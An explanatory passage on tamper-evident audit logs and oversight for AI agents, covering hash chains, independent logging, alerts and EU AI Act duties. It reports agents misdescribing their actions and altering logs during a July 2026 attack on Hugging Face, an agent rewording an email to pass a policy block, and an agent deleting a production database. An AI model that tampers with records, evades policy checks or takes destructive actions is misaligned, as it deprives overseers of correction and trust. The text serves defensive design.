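A ledger may also help the model. GPT-6.1-Sol completed all 150 approved tasks when Deng and colleagues added a ledger to its prompt, and 142 of the same tasks without one. The difference is eight tasks and could be due to chance. A ledger in the prompt is only a reminder, so the broker needs its own copy.

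The evidence for Bindschaedler and colleagues' design is also limited. They tested it on artificial workflow plans and records of past decisions about code, translations and writing, not in a working system.

Strict binding requires a new approval for every small change, and more requests lead to more fatigue. One solution is to approve a range instead of a single value, which Kodathala and colleagues' design allows if the person approves the limits explicitly. For example, a reviewer could let `clean.py` delete up to 2,000 duplicate records from `reviews-v4`, once, before 6 p.m. The script could then delete 1,480 or 1,510 records under the same approval, but it would need a new one to delete 2,001 or to work on another dataset.

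## Logs that the agent cannot alter

Suppose an online shop discovers in March that its review-sorting model has been marking complaints as praise since January. To find the cause, staff need to know which job trained the model, what data it used, who approved it for production and which rules applied at the time. The agent that did the work may no longer have any of this in its context. Staff can still find out if the system recorded requests, decisions and effects in an audit log that the agent can't change.

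### What an entry contains

The entry for the fine-tuning job described earlier might look like this:

```
job:        5521 (key reviews-017)
requested:  3 November, 14:02, by agent-7 for user alice
request:    finetune, 4 GPUs, up to 6 hours
code:       lab/train, version 8f3c21
data:       reviews-v4
policy:     version 31
decision:   accepted by rule "50 GPU-hours or less"
approver:   none needed
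ran:        15:10 to 19:40, 18 GPU-hours, $62.82
effects:    2 files written to runs/agent-7/reviews
network:    no connections
outputs:    model (hash 5d90), training log (hash b1a7)
```

The policy version matters because rules change. If the lab later lowers its threshold from 50 GPU-hours to 20, a reader who didn't know the version might think the broker had accepted this 24 GPU-hour request by mistake. The code and data versions let staff rerun the job, and the hashes let them check whether the model in the shop is the one this job produced.

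The approver line is useful even when nobody had to approve the job. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events a log contains. If a log leaves out approvers, readers can't tell whether a person approved each promotion. SageMaker's `Approved` status has this problem, because either a person or a program can set it.

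These facts become available at different times, so in practice the broker writes separate entries for the request, the decision and the result, and a log viewer combines them by job number. The broker should write the first two before the job starts.

### Who writes the record

An agent shouldn't write the log of its own actions, because it may describe them wrongly, as some agents in RSI Arena did, or try to hide them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some of the OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face altered logs of their own actions, although investigators didn't see them succeed in editing the source record.

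The broker receives each request and makes each decision, so it can record both first-hand. Its record of effects is less reliable. One of the n8n workflows that Deng and colleagues tested wrote "Approved" in its record after a person had clicked to reject. The systems that the broker acts on should therefore record the effects. Slurm records when a job ran and on which machine, and a storage service can log which files changed. An agent can still add a note on why it wanted the job, as long as the log labels the note as the agent's own account.

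The log also needs protection from the broker, since an attacker who took over the broker could otherwise erase the evidence. A separate log service, under another account, can let the broker add entries but not change or delete them. The people who run the log service, and anyone who breaks into it, could still edit the entries, but hash chaining makes such edits visible.

### How a hash chain works

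In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the entry's own content and on the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' requests on a separate machine, also includes a sequence number:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ is its hash, and H is the hash function. The three entries for job 5521 could look like this, with invented four-character hashes in place of real ones, which usually have 64 characters.

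| Number | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent-7 requests 4 GPUs for 6 hours | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | Policy version 31 accepts the request as job 5521 | a41f | 7c02 |
| 3 | Job 5521 ends after writing 2 files | 7c02 | e95b |

1. The log service takes a fixed starting value, 0000, together with the number 1 and the text of the request. The hash of all three is a41f.
2. It takes a41f, the number 2 and the text of the decision, and gets 7c02.
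3. It takes 7c02, the number 3 and the text of the result, and gets e95b.

Suppose someone changes "4 GPUs" to "2 GPUs" in entry 1. A program that checks the log recalculates the hash and gets 19d8, which doesn't match the stored a41f. If the person also replaces the stored hash with 19d8, it won't match entry 2, which still lists a41f as the previous hash. Deleting entry 2 would leave a gap in the numbering, and entry 3 would refer to a hash that no remaining entry has.

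But someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash after a change. They can also remove entry 3, because the first two entries are a valid chain without it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that a clever attacker can undo records of tampering that are stored inside the system.

The solution is to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, recommends signing the hash periodically or storing it with a separate trusted service. If an outside service holds e95b, an altered or shortened chain can be detected because it ends in a different hash. An attacker could still remove entries added since the log service last sent out a copy, which is up to an hour of entries if it sends copies hourly. For high-risk systems, *AuthGuard-R* suggests signing or storing the hash after every privileged action.

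None of these techniques is new. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agents' sessions, traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that identify websites, uses a related structure across the internet.

### What a valid chain can't prove

A hash chain protects an entry only after the broker has written it. If the broker copied the wrong dataset name from the agent's script into entry 1, the chain preserves that error.

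Unrecorded events are a bigger problem because they leave no gap in the numbering. In the earlier example of a forgotten access token, the agent publishes private code without going through the broker, and every hash in the broker's log is still correct. For this reason, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another logging design, excludes completeness from its goals. It guarantees the integrity of the events it receives, but not that every event reaches it.

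*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's surrounding program kept about itself. A hash chain on that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the program flagged all 28. Who writes the log matters far more for catching missing events than the cryptography used to protect it.

An operator can look for missing events by comparing independent records. A nightly program could match the broker's entries with those of the storage service, the scheduler and the network filter. A file change with no matching broker entry would mean that something had bypassed the broker or that the broker had lost an entry. This check could have revealed the forgotten token if the code-hosting service kept its own log of uploads.

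Proving that an agent followed its rules takes more evidence than proving that it broke them. As *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* explains, one authentic record of a forbidden action, together with a complete list of what the agent was allowed to do, is enough to show a violation. Showing that no violation occurred requires independent records that would have captured any forbidden action.

Tallam adds that investigators must be able to tell a missing record from a period when nothing happened. The broker could write a short entry every minute, even when idle, so that an hour without entries points to a fault.

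### The cost of recording

Nian and colleagues measured the overhead with Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls. Aegis scans each call's arguments for signs of danger, applies the policy, and then allows the call, blocks it or passes it to a person. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record.

Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. It added no more than 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users wouldn't notice the delay. At the median delay, an agent that made 1,000 calls overnight would lose about 8 seconds.

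In separate tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had selected and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Nian and colleagues ran these small tests on their own tool, and they say that independent replication would strengthen their case. They also didn't fully audit a working system. The timing result is still believable, because hashing and signing a short record takes very little computation, and most of the 8.3 milliseconds probably went on the network round trip and the checks.

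### Recording actions that nobody means to block

Tallam argues against recording only the actions that need a decision, even though most of an agent's actions are harmless. A broker that is present only where it might block something has no record of the agent's other actions, and later decisions can depend on them. For instance, Kaptein and colleagues' policy against data leaks works only if the broker has recorded what the agent read, even though the broker was never meant to block the reading.

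Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy block, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that was sent, investigators can't tell whether the agent corrected an honest mistake or found wording that got past the policy. The log should therefore include refused requests and retries as well as successful actions.

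Storage is the weakest objection to recording everything. If each entry takes 2 KB, 100 agents that each make 1,000 calls a night produce about 73 GB of logs a year, roughly the size of nine copies of a 4-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter. Full copies of every file an agent reads or writes would take up far more space, but the log needs only a location and a hash for most of those files.

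Privacy is a more serious concern, because a detailed log can become a second copy of a company's most sensitive data, open to different people and perhaps kept longer than the original. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that complete records can conflict with laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which require organizations to keep as little personal data as they can. They name several possible solutions but haven't tested whether the logs would still be good enough for an audit with these in place.

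*aiAuthZ* offers a partial answer. It encrypts the contents of each request separately and erases them after a set period, but keeps the entry itself. The chain depends on hashes of the contents, so it remains valid after the erasure, which the system records in a new entry. However, someone with the hash of a short, predictable value, such as a phone number, could hash every possible number until one matched. Mixing a secret into each hash, and deleting that secret along with the contents, prevents this.

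Passwords and keys should never reach the log. If an agent puts a token in a command and the broker records the whole command, everyone who can read the log can use the token. The broker should scan each entry and redact any credentials it finds before writing it to the log. The scan will miss some, so the operator should also limit who can read the log.

These objections are good reasons to store less about each action, but not to stop observing actions. For an ordinary read, the broker can record only the time, the file's name and its sensitivity level. For an email to a customer or a model promotion, it should keep the exact content, because someone may later need to compare it with what the reviewer approved.

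### Reading the log in time

A log doesn't stop anything unless someone with the authority to act reads it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly argues that companies need more than an organizational chart to prove human oversight. It wants evidence of a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the events that trigger an intervention, the route for escalating a problem, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

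OpenAI had several early warnings before the July incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May, one of the company's teams noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on June 27. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI found out only after another alert on July 19. The company had evidence of trouble for more than seven weeks, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was.

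OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with these behaviors in mind.

People can't read every log entry, so an operator has to choose which ones they review. Random sampling is the simplest method, but it often misses rare events. If a reviewer reads 10 of the 500 jobs that Athanor's agents ran, the chance of seeing the only harmful one is 2%. If 20 of the jobs are harmful, the chance of seeing at least one is about 34%. Sampling is more useful for estimating how often common problems occur, and for checking an automated reviewer by rereading some of the entries it passed.

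Alerts suit events that should almost never happen, such as a break in the hash chain, a file change with no matching request, or an attempt to edit the broker's rules. A fixed rule can detect these without any information about the agent's intent.

A model can review the rest for suspicious sequences, but it will raise false alarms. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode's classifier, 10,000 harmless actions a day would produce 40 false alarms. If each took five minutes to check, a person would spend more than three hours a day on them. The system could page someone at once for the most severe alerts and leave the others for a daily review. The log may also contain text from web pages and emails, including instructions meant to mislead the reviewing model, so the model shouldn't be able to change the log or release a held action.

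OpenAI now sends automated alerts to researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, it expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible default because they pause when they are unsure, without having to prove harm first. But an agent can do serious damage in much less than 30 minutes. The one at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds. Alerts can limit an incident that unfolds over hours or days, but quick, irreversible actions still need a gate.

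### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Some organizations will soon have a legal duty to keep logs. The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and let the provider monitor it after sale and the organization using it monitor its operation.

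The article lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

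An agent that trains experimental models for a lab would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants probably would. Article 12 doesn't mention tamper evidence or require a separate component to write the log, so an organization that wants to rely on its logs in a dispute should do more than the article requires.

*Article 19*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. The IAPP notes that the same minimum applies to organizations using the systems. Six months may be too short for errors that take a long time to appear, such as mislabeled training data.
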